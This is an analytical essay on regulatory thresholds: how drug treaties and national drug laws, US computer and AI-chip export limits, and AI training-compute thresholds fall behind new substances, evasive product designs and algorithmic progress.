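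Governments disagreed about how to treat a drug while the WHO was deciding. The United States wanted a notification to restrict the drug automatically to research quantities, arguing that a government would not report a drug without some evidence against it. Opponents said this would keep useful medicines from patients and conflict with several countries' laws. A government might also report a harmless drug to hold back a foreign competitor. Britain suggested letting the Commission make the final decision, since it might be quicker than the WHO, but many members did not want responsibility for a technical judgment.

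Article 2 was the compromise. It let the Commission provisionally place a drug under Group I controls by a simple majority, in a decision that bound all parties. Sweden would have preferred a non-binding recommendation. A United Nations paper written while the Protocol was still a draft supported the provisional power because governments would otherwise lose a year or more.

The Protocol extended international control to drugs of any chemical structure, but it dropped the presumption against new products. Article 11 of the 1931 convention kept a new morphine derivative off the market until the government concerned approved it, whereas the Protocol let a firm sell a new synthetic drug until some government reported it and the Commission or the WHO acted. A United Nations record shows that in May 1949 the British delegate to the Commission cited heptazone, a relative of methadone that had been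 released before the WHO could act.

This loss followed from the wider scope, because a government can ban products in advance only if it knows which products the ban covers. The 1931 convention identified them by chemical family, phenanthrene or ecgonine. The Commission said in the mid-1950s that nobody had yet found a similar description for synthetic drugs, of which there could in theory be an unlimited number. Governments also couldn't easily control the raw materials, because other industries used the same chemicals. A test based on a drug's effects could cover all of these drugs, but someone had to study each one.

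The gap between first sale and control could last a year or so, or about six months if the research was prompt, because the Commission usually met in spring and the WHO's experts in autumn. Traffickers had apparently not exploited this gap by 1956, probably because governments and most manufacturers knew of the danger. The drafters could not count on such a good outcome, which, unlike Article 11, depended partly on the good faith of companies.

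### Fourteen drugs in 1950 and 1951

Turkey was the first country to use the Protocol, sending a notification about pethidine on 13 July 1950. The United States sent a notification on 17 October 1950 that named fourteen drugs, including pethidine and methadone, and enclosed research from its Public Health Service hospital at Lexington, Kentucky.

The Secretary-General sent the papers to the WHO, the Commission and the other parties on 15 November, 29 days after the notification. The WHO reported its findings on 29 January 1951, 75 days later. It placed ten of the drugs in Group I as addictive, and dihydrocodeine and acetyldihydrocodeine in Group II because manufacturers could convert them into addictive drugs. The Secretary-General told governments of these decisions on 5 March, 35 days later.

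Twelve drugs came under binding control 139 days after the notification, and passing documents along took 64 of those days. The WHO's experts had put off the other two, then known as NU-1932 and NU-2206, until their next session. The Commission placed both under provisional control at its session between 10 April and 24 May 1951. All fourteen were under control in just over seven months, less than half the time the League had taken with the morphine esters.

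The comparison makes the Protocol look somewhat faster than it was. WHO experts had met in January 1949 and January 1950 and had already found some of the synthetic drugs addictive, so their research began before October 1950. The American delegate had also sent the Secretary-General two lists of synthetic drugs earlier in 1950, apparently in January. But only a party to the Protocol could start the procedure, and the United States did not become one until 11 September. Counted from January, it took about fourteen months to bring the first twelve drugs under control.

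By 1956 the Protocol had brought more than thirty drugs under control, more than all the other drug treaties together. The Commission had not needed to use its provisional power again, because the WHO was working quickly. Only 47 states had joined by March 1956, against about 70 for the 1931 convention, but they included all eleven main manufacturing countries named in the Protocol. Many others cooperated without joining. A 1953 United Nations survey found that at least 48 countries had national controls on pethidine, including 15 where the Protocol was not in force.

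### How much of the delay was due to the war

Pethidine came under binding control nearly twelve years after Eisleb and Schaumann published their results. The Second World War, which began eleven weeks after publication, took up six of those years. Governments then had to transfer the League's drug work to the United Nations, and the WHO did not formally exist until April 1948.

Dihydrocodeine, then sold as paracodeine, shows the effect of the war most directly. Experts believed that it was not addictive, so Article 10 of the 1925 convention did not apply, but they knew that a chemist could easily turn it into a drug that was. Article 11 of the 1931 convention did not apply either, because the drug was already in use when governments signed it. The League was discussing this omission by May 1937 and had a special protocol drafted to add this one drug. The protocol had still not been adopted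 two years later, when the war prevented the conference that was to adopt it. Dihydrocodeine finally came under control in March 1951, as one of the American fourteen.

A broader Article 11 might not have done much about pethidine in 1939. The German government could have avoided the interim limit by accepting the claim that the drug was not addictive. The Health Committee would then have needed evidence of addiction, which usually takes years of medical use to gather, and the countries that held the evidence were soon at war with one another. The treaty's wording was probably not the main obstacle to controlling pethidine during those years.

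Methadone is a better test of the wording because its medical use began after the war. If Article 11 had covered it, the interim limit on manufacture could have applied from its first sale in 1947. A binding decision could have followed the WHO experts' session of January 1949, about two years before the actual decision. In the meantime, governments drafted, signed and ratified a new agreement, which came into force on 1 December 1949. No government sent in a notification until more than seven months later.

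## Drug schedules since 1961

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced the earlier agreements and moved their lists of controlled drugs into schedules, annexes that the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs can amend by a vote, without a new treaty. The convention came into force in December 1964, but in 1999 Bayer and Ghodse still put the usual gap between the official detection of a new drug on the illicit market and its international control at four years. This suggests that fixed lists had not caused the lag between chemistry and drug law.

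### How a drug joins the 1961 schedules

Article 3 of the convention (United Nations, 1964) sets out the steps for adding a drug to the schedules. A government or the WHO sends the Secretary-General evidence about the drug, whereas under the 1948 Protocol only a government could do this. The Secretary-General passes the evidence to the other governments, the Commission and the WHO. The WHO's experts then apply almost the same test as in 1925, considering whether the drug is "liable to similar abuse and productive of similar ill effects" as the drugs on the two main schedules, or whether a chemist could convert it into one of them.

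If the WHO recommends control, the Commission decides by a simple majority vote. The decision binds each country on the day it receives the Secretary-General's notice. A government that objects has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, but it must apply the controls in the meantime. The Commission can also impose provisional controls before the WHO has finished its assessment. It can remove a drug from the schedules or move it to a less strict one if the WHO recommends the change.

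The WHO's finding had been final under the Protocol. In 1961 governments added a political step by giving the final decision to the Commission, whose members represent states. The new schedules were stricter than the old lists in that Schedule I automatically covers the esters of the drugs it names, so nobody could repeat the benzoylmorphine trade.

### A second treaty for amphetamines, barbiturates and LSD

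The 1961 test compares a new drug with drugs already on the schedules, which were mostly opiates, cocaine and cannabis. Bayer writes in *Development of the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, 1971* that negotiators had concentrated on drugs from plants. Barbiturates, which are sedatives, and hallucinogens such as LSD have effects quite different from those of the scheduled drugs. Amphetamines are a less clear case because, like cocaine, they are stimulants.

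The wording of the test was only part of the problem, because governments could have amended the 1961 convention to cover all three groups. Bayer and Ghodse report that most members of the Commission repeatedly rejected this because they feared that a huge number of ordinary medicines would dilute the narcotics system. In many countries, thousands of products contained barbiturates. One country later exempted 1,724 products with small amounts of one barbiturate, phenobarbital, from some of the controls. Several industrial countries were also reluctant to restrict international trade in these drugs, and for decades most governments thought national controls were enough.

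Governments concluded the Convention on Psychotropic Substances in Vienna on 21 February 1971. It initially covered 32 substances and took five and a half years to come into force. The table compares its procedure with the earlier one, using the text in the United Nations' *Convention on psychotropic substances* (1976).

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Similar abuse and ill effects to a listed drug, or convertible into one | Dependence plus certain effects on the brain, or similar abuse and ill effects to a listed substance; in either case, also evidence of an actual or likely public health and social problem |
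| Basis of the Commission's decision | The WHO's recommendation | The WHO's assessment, which settles medical and scientific questions, plus economic, social, legal and administrative factors |
| Majority | Simple | Two-thirds |
| Takes effect | On receipt of the notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Control while the WHO decides | The Commission can impose it | Each government considers whether to apply it |

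A government that opts out must still license manufacturers and traders and respect other countries' import bans. This requirement is stronger than Article 10 of the 1925 convention, which let a country ignore a new listing completely.

The Commission's draft had been tougher. An article in its Bulletin on Narcotics, *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), lists what changed when 71 states met in Vienna. The conference dropped the draft's ban on opting out of the two strictest schedules and its requirement for provisional control of the most dangerous substances. It also took several medicines off the initial list, including the tranquilliser diazepam (Valium).

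Bayer and Ghodse complain that the 1971 convention gave up the "similarity concept" of the earlier treaties, so the WHO has to assess every new drug separately. The convention did keep similarity to a listed substance as one way to meet its test. Its requirement for evidence of a public health problem probably causes more delay, because little such evidence can exist in a drug's first months on sale.

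### The schedules against new drugs

Until the 1980s or so, most new drugs of abuse began as medicines. Many now come from clandestine chemists looking for substances the law does not cover. UN officials use the term "new psychoactive substances" for drugs of abuse that were outside the treaties when they appeared. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 of them to a monitoring system the UN drugs office, UNODC (2026), has run since 2013. Ten months earlier, UNODC (2025) had counted 1,396.

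Even these counts are incomplete at first. As of October 2025, UNODC had reports of 688 substances on the market in 2024. By June 2026 the figure for the same year had risen to 755, including 118 never reported before, according to Global Issues' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026).

The treaty schedules grow much more slowly than new substances appear. The 1961 schedules listed 138 drugs in 2025. Countries reported 110 substances for the first time in 2025 and the first part of 2026, and in March 2026 the Commission voted to control three. Two are nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, and the third imitates cannabis. Adding a single drug can take a long time, and UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives the dates for these three.

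| Substance | First report | Binding control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 2023 | 29 May 2026 | About 3 years |
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 2021 | 29 May 2026 | About 5 years |
| MDMB-FUBINACA (synthetic cannabinoid) | 2015 | 25 November 2026 | About 11 years |

The cannabinoid came under control later than the nitazenes because it went into the 1971 schedules, with their wait of 180 days.

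The formal procedure accounts for little of the delay. The WHO's experts met on 20–22 October 2025, and UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026) reported their recommendations on 22 January 2026. The Commission voted in March, and the Secretary-General sent out the notices on 29 May. Binding control of the nitazenes came seven months after the experts' meeting. Sending the notices took about eleven weeks of that time, compared with 35 days in 1951.

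Most of the delay came before the experts met. Laboratories have to identify a new drug, and the WHO needs evidence of harm before it can recommend anything. An AI regulator with a quick procedure for changing a threshold could also lose years if nobody is responsible for collecting the evidence for a change.

Some of the delay was reasonable. Laboratories seldom found MDMB-FUBINACA until 2024, when detections rose from 5 a year to 18, and a worldwide ban on a drug that hardly anyone took would have achieved little. UNODC puts the average life of a new substance in a national market at less than two years, so many disappear without treaty control. The Commission tries to pick the harmful ones that last. Three out of 110 is therefore a poor measure of its success, though five years is a long time to leave a strong opioid unscheduled.

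### Controlling a whole family

National governments can move faster through class-wide control, in which a law describes a chemical structure and the ways a chemist might alter it. Every substance that fits the description is controlled, including those nobody has made yet.

Fentanyl was the first opioid that large countries controlled together with its chemical relatives as a group. It is a hospital painkiller many times stronger than morphine, and chemists can change its molecule to produce analogues with similar effects. When drugs were listed by name, each analogue needed its own entry. China began controlling them together on 1 May 2019. Its rule named four kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covered any substance with one or more of them. The United States had introduced a similar rule in February 2018, but only as a temporary order that Congress had to keep extending. The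 HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025.

China listed ten nitazenes by name in 2024 and the whole family from 1 July 2025. By June 2026 the Chinese list contained 412 named substances and three complete families, according to Xinhua's *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control* (2026). Japan's list shows more clearly how many substances class definitions can add. Of the 2,484 entries in the health ministry's (MHLW) *List of "Designated Substances" in Japan* (2026), 359 are listed individually and 2,125 through class definitions.

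The method resembles Article 11 of the 1931 convention, which also defined drugs by chemical family. Each modern definition covers a single family, and there is still none for synthetic drugs as a whole. The UN has not adopted a family-wide definition for the nitazenes, and was still adding them to its schedules one at a time in 2026, a year after China had banned them all.

### From nitazenes to orphines

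Supply fell soon after the nitazene controls, at least in the United States. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat, found that reports of nitazenes from US forensic laboratories rose steadily from 2020 to 2024 and then almost halved in 2025. Reports fell from 761 to 188 in Ohio and from 190 to 85 in Florida. Experts told Bellingcat that the Chinese measures of 2024 and 2025 had played a big part, though local efforts may have helped.

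Meanwhile orphines, a family of opioids with a different chemical structure, appeared. US laboratories reported them 17 times in 2024 and 165 times in 2025. By November 2026 orphine-related overdoses had killed 71 people in Tennessee alone. UNODC (2026) also noted that detections increased after the Chinese nitazene ban, and called the pattern consistent with "adaptive substitution". In *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, the journalist Green (2026) describes several papers by the drug researcher David Zhu in which controls on one substance led to the spread of newer ones.

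The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. Cychlorphine, the orphine that countries report most often, was already spreading in 2024, before China banned the nitazenes as a family. The ten individual listings that year could have encouraged the switch, or dealers may have wanted a cheap, strong drug.

The replacement was also far from complete in 2025. Nitazene reports fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida together, while orphine reports rose by 148 in the whole country. This comparison probably overstates the ban's benefit, because some orphines are stronger than fentanyl and routine tests are likely to miss them. Nitazenes have not disappeared either, and a ban in China does little to stop production in the United States. In November 2026, sheriff's deputies in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, found what US drug officials called the first known large American nitazene laboratory,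 according to Silverman's Newsweek article *What Are Nitazenes?*.

Fentanyl is a reason not to expect too much of class-wide rules. Seven years after China adopted one for fentanyl, the drug remains by far the leading cause of US overdose deaths. China has since extended its controls to the chemicals traffickers use to make it. Xinhua's *La Chine durcit le contrôle des substances apparentées à l'orphine* (2026) reports that China has added sixteen of these precursors to its controls on exports to the United States, Mexico and Canada since November 2025.

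The chemist Paul Janssen explored a wide range of orphines in the 1960s, according to the council that advises the British government on drug misuse (ACMD, 2026). Only one, bezitramide, became a commercial medicine, and it was added to the 1961 schedules in 1969. Bezitramide works because the body turns it into another compound, which is still not on the UN schedules. Suppliers are now trying other orphines because fentanyls and nitazenes are increasingly controlled. As with benzoylmorphine in the 1920s, they are choosing drugs for their legal status, and they can find the recipes in old patents and papers.

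China banned the orphines as a family from 1 October 2026, fifteen months after it banned the nitazenes. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, told Bellingcat that there was "no particular reason to think that it will stabilise".

A class definition can also have gaps. Germany recently adopted one for the orphines that includes variants nobody has reported yet. But ACMD points out that the definition doesn't cover the relatives of bezitramide, including etodezitramide, which several European websites were already advertising. According to Moens, the EU's drugs agency has linked etodezitramide to 14 deaths in three member states.

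### Medicines and research

A wider definition would close such gaps but also catch more harmless or potentially useful substances, which is the main objection to class-wide control. Small changes to a molecule can alter its effects completely. Janssen's work also produced benperidol and droperidol, which doctors use as antipsychotics. They are structurally related to the orphines but have much weaker opioid effects. The ACMD therefore wants a British definition to be narrow enough to exclude such medicines.

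The Chinese definition appears in Xinhua's *关于将奥啡类物质整类列入《非药用类麻醉药品和精神药品目录》的公告* (2026), the official announcement of the ban. It covers substances that differ from either of two reference drugs in any of several listed ways, one of which allows almost any group of atoms at a particular place on the molecule. Read literally, the definition seems to include benperidol. However, the ban is part of a catalogue of non-medicinal drugs, and the announcement provides for an adjustment if a covered substance is found to have a medical, industrial or scientific use.

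The compound SR-17018 came out of publicly funded American work on safer treatments for pain and opioid dependence. In August 2026 the US Drug Enforcement Administration moved to place it in the strictest US schedule under emergency powers. The advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy objected in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) that this could obstruct research. But SR-17018 is also an orphine, and UNODC cites a survey of online drug markets in which it made up 48 per cent of the orphines identified. ACMD wants Britain to control it by name. The American order also names it, so the objection applies to any strict listing, but a class definition extends the same restrictions to compounds that no one has tested.

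Defenders of class-wide control reply that exemptions can deal with this. Japan exempts scientific use, and the HALT Fentanyl Act simplified registration for researchers who work with drugs in the strictest schedule. In Britain, the ACMD proposes to exclude by name any licensed medicine that its definition turns out to cover. It also consulted the medicines regulator, which had no record of clinical trials or licence applications for the orphines in the report.

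These exemptions protect known medicines well. They are less help with a compound whose value nobody has discovered, because no company or hospital has a reason to ask for its exclusion. Getting a research permit takes time and money, so some chemists will prefer to study something else. The amount of research lost this way is hard to measure because nobody records the experiments that were never started.

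Class-wide control is supposed to save time, but checking for useful medicines also takes time. In 2022 ACMD advised that Britain should consider a class definition if more drugs like brorphine appeared. In April 2026 it set out three options. The government could adopt ACMD's definition at once, consult further on the wording, which would delay control, or put seven named orphines under a temporary order while it prepared the permanent rules. A 2016 law already prohibits the supply of almost any psychoactive substance in Britain, whatever its structure, but with lighter penalties. It also makes possession in prison an offence. Because that law excludes drugs controlled under the main drugs act, the temporary order would have made it legal for prisoners to possess the seven drugs.

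## US export limits on computers and AI chips

US export controls on computers are a closer precedent for AI compute thresholds than the drug treaties, because they also use computing power as a proxy for danger. American officials have been revising the numerical limits for more than thirty years. However, most of these limits apply to a machine's speed rather than to a total amount of computation.

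### The limits of the 1990s

The US government wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons designers and code-breakers. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated by formula from a computer's design. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a research report for Congress. Until then, supercomputers had been rare, and American firms had made almost all of them.

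From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Exporters needed no licence to sell computers to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. They could sell almost no fast computers to Tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. The threshold mattered most in Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

The table shows the general limit up to 1994 and the Tier 3 limit after that. The figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress.

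| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Machines near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Early supercomputers, in the low hundreds |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Widely sold computers of 4,000–5,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | – |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 civilian | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | An eight-processor computer of 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
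| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A 32-processor server, expected in early 2002 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Ordinary computers kept reaching the earlier limits. In August 2000 the industry expected to be selling a mass-market processor of 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn, three times the speed at which a military buyer in China had needed a licence in 1996. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

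Raising the limit removed a lot of paperwork. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, after the new tiers took effect.

### How officials chose the numbers

Officials chose the August 2000 limit by asking companies what they would be selling within six months. The companies listed a 26,000 MTOPS computer, and the President set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration added that limit to the regulations in October, in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), three months before the President raised it again.

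The 2002 increase raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS before computers that fast were common. An industry group had asked for the increase, and the President's report justified it by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only one was making such a server and several others had no plans to.

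Congress had tried to prevent this kind of decision with a 1997 law that required the President to justify each increase in the limit. He had to report which comparable computers other countries could supply, what military uses those computers had and how those uses would affect US security. In practice the reports dealt mainly with supply. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers below the new limit.

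Although a computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, the 1990s limits became over-inclusive, mainly because so many people could buy these machines that licensing them achieved little. Whether they were that easy to buy was disputed. A Stanford University study for the government had concluded in 1995 that exports of computers of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, but GAO found in 1998 that the study offered no evidence for this. GAO's own analysis suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

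Some outdated thresholds stayed in the rules because nobody looked for them. One rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. After 1998 the main limit was at least 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered any controlled computer, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a desktop processor from the 1980s.

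### Replacing the measure

GAO's 2000 audit called the control system ineffective and MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The main problem was clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on one task. Exporters could ship each machine without a licence, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, from readily available parts. Government scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

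MTOPS also ranked single machines badly. It depended mostly on processor clock speed and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added that the formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap multimedia chips did very quickly. Counting these operations could double a machine's apparent power for scientific work.

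In April 2006 the Bureau replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure is a weight multiplied by the number of additions and multiplications a computer can do each second on 64-bit numbers, the long format that scientific work needs. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and one teraflop is a trillion operations per second.

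The new limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau thought vector machines were more valuable for national security, and the weights let it control them more strictly without restricting commercial systems of the same raw speed.

Changing the measure took much longer than changing the number. The Stanford study described MTOPS as a poor benchmark in 1995, and people began proposing replacements in 1999. In April 2005, the United States proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. The group agreed that December, and the American rule followed four months later. Most of the ten-year delay came before the formal procedure began, as with the nitazenes.

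The new measure did not solve the problem of clustering. The Bureau set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese organisations had already built clusters of that power from commercial parts. GAO auditors complained in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 over other values. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence. The limit soon needed raising too. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Wassenaar members agreed on an increase in December 2009, and the President's report on it went to Congress in February 2011.

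### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train AI models. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

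The second condition existed because no single chip can train a large model. Thousands of chips divide the work and constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave chips idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by designing a chip that failed either one.

By early November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data-transfer links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. In March 2023 it added the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Both products existed because of a gap in the rules, as benzoylmorphine had in the 1920s.

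The Bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-transfer condition. The revised rule controlled chips with a processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as a response to buyers who might use many small chips instead of one restricted chip.

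If a manufacturer cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of about 2,500, well below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the whole chip, about 6. Each half would still need a licence, because the 2023 rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. A lower category covered less dense chips, in some cases from a TPP of 2,400.

Within a month, press reports described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368. It was much slower at training than the H100 but read data from memory faster, which helps when running a finished model. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and other chips with similar memory or data-transfer speeds.

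### The rules in force in December 2026

The government partly reversed course within months. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would license the H20, and in December President Trump announced that companies could sell the much stronger H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They apply a presumption of denial to chips at or above either figure.

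The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X has 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The rule names both chips as examples. As in August 2000, officials seem to have put the limit just above a product they had decided to allow.

Two conditions in the January rule also make it harder to design a chip to fit the limit. The chip must have been on sale in the United States by the time of the rule, which Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) dates to 13 January 2026. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. On a literal reading, a new chip made only for China could not meet either condition, however slow it was.

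A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-owned buyers.

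According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the threshold for certain data-centre access is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. The government is therefore counting the combined power of many chips. GAO criticised it in 2000 for not doing this with clusters.

Each attempt to stop evasion has added another number or a judgment about the buyer, so numerical limits, which are supposed to be simple to apply, have become much more complicated. An exporter who wants to sell H200s to China must have an independent American laboratory test samples and describe how the buyer will screen its own customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule alone is 132 pages long.

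### How quickly substitutes appeared

The table compares the time Nvidia took to offer a compliant chip with the time the government took to respond.

| Rule | First substitute | Time from rule | Government response | Time from substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800, early November 2022 | 1 month | Revised rule, 17 October 2023 | 11 months |
| 17 October 2023 | H20, reported in November 2023 | Under 1 month | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 17 months |

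The first row slightly understates how long Nvidia took. In August 2022 the company disclosed a government letter that already required licences for the A100 and H100, using the same pair of conditions as the October rule. The A800 followed about ten weeks after that letter. The H20 dates are for the first reports, and large deliveries began only in 2024. Even so, Nvidia took weeks to adapt, while the government took about a year or more.

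Companies had asked for more notice before the 2022 rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers, but under that rule Chinese firms had eleven months to buy A800s.

The MTOPS limits were mostly over-inclusive. Ordinary computers improved until they exceeded the limit, and the government solved this by raising it, so manufacturers did not need to design slower products for China. Clusters were an exception because they gave buyers more computing power than the limit allowed, although the parts were already on sale for other purposes. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were under-inclusive because a manufacturer designed products that fell just outside their conditions. Fixing that required a different definition of what the rules covered.

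A company that loses sales because a limit covers too much has good reason to complain, as the computer industry did before the 2002 increase, but a company selling a chip that falls just below the limit does not. Officials who wait for industry to ask for a revision will therefore hear mostly requests to loosen the rule.

### What a leaky limit can still do

Defenders of these controls argue that a limit can be worth having even if determined buyers get around it, because those buyers pay more and wait longer. Some evidence from the MTOPS period supports this. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Defense Department also concluded in a 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department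 disagreed and thought clustering had made control ineffective. But GAO noted in 2002 that countries of concern had struggled to build the kind of computers that the new limit would let them import.

McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. After the bloc collapsed, the "woeful state" of its technology became clear. Central planning probably caused much of this backwardness, which is therefore weak evidence of what the controls achieved.

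The H800 is a better test. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, which performed about as well as leading American models of the time. The limit made more work for DeepSeek's engineers, who had to plan the training around the chip's slower links, but it did not keep them from building a competitive model. It would presumably have hindered a firm with less skilled engineers more.

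The limits on later chips are harder to judge because China has been restricting imports too. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, needed both American export licences and Chinese import licences. By then Chinese-made chips dominated the home market, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Export limits may have helped Chinese chipmakers by keeping Nvidia's best products away from their customers, which would reduce the value of any delay the limits caused.

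## How a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Nvidia designed the A800 specifically to fall under the American export limit, but a threshold on training compute can lose coverage even when nobody is trying to avoid it. Researchers look for ways to train good models with fewer operations regardless of the law, which makes a fixed threshold under-inclusive. The threshold also becomes over-inclusive, because the largest developers have been spending more on each training run, and a number that once identified the leading models now applies to many others.

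### The same ability from less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the training compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose it divides that compute by a factor g every year. If lawmakers choose a threshold T0 because models of that size have some worrying ability, then after t years a developer can produce the same ability with

T0 / g^t

operations, while the law still says T0.

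*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for g, based on past progress. If g is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds after three years to a required compute of about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall by a factor of 27. If g is 60, the required compute falls by a factor of 216,000, to about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The table adds a middle value of 10 and converts the three-year figures into time on a single A100 chip running at full speed.

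| Progress per year (g) | Same ability after 1 year (FLOP) | Same ability after 3 years (FLOP) | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 38 years |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | Under 2 days |

The last row is hard to believe. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. If the compute needed to train an equally able model had fallen by a factor of 60 each year, one A100 could have done it in less than four days by March 2026, and nobody is known to have come close. A factor of 60 may describe a year or two of progress at some levels of ability, but it can't have compounded for three years from GPT-4's level.

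Even in the first row, where g is 3, a fixed threshold is wrong by a factor of ten after about two years, which is already a problem for a regulator. If g is 10, this takes one year.

### Where the estimates come from

Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they work it out from models that developers have already released. They mostly use one of two methods.

One method starts from a scaling law. A common version, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, use in their own work, is

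L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. To measure progress, researchers let each parameter and each token count for more every year, as though a model trained in 2020 were larger than a model of the same size trained in 2019. They then look for the yearly growth that best fits the real models. Applied to language models from 2012 to 2023, this method gave the much-quoted figure of about 3 times a year. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

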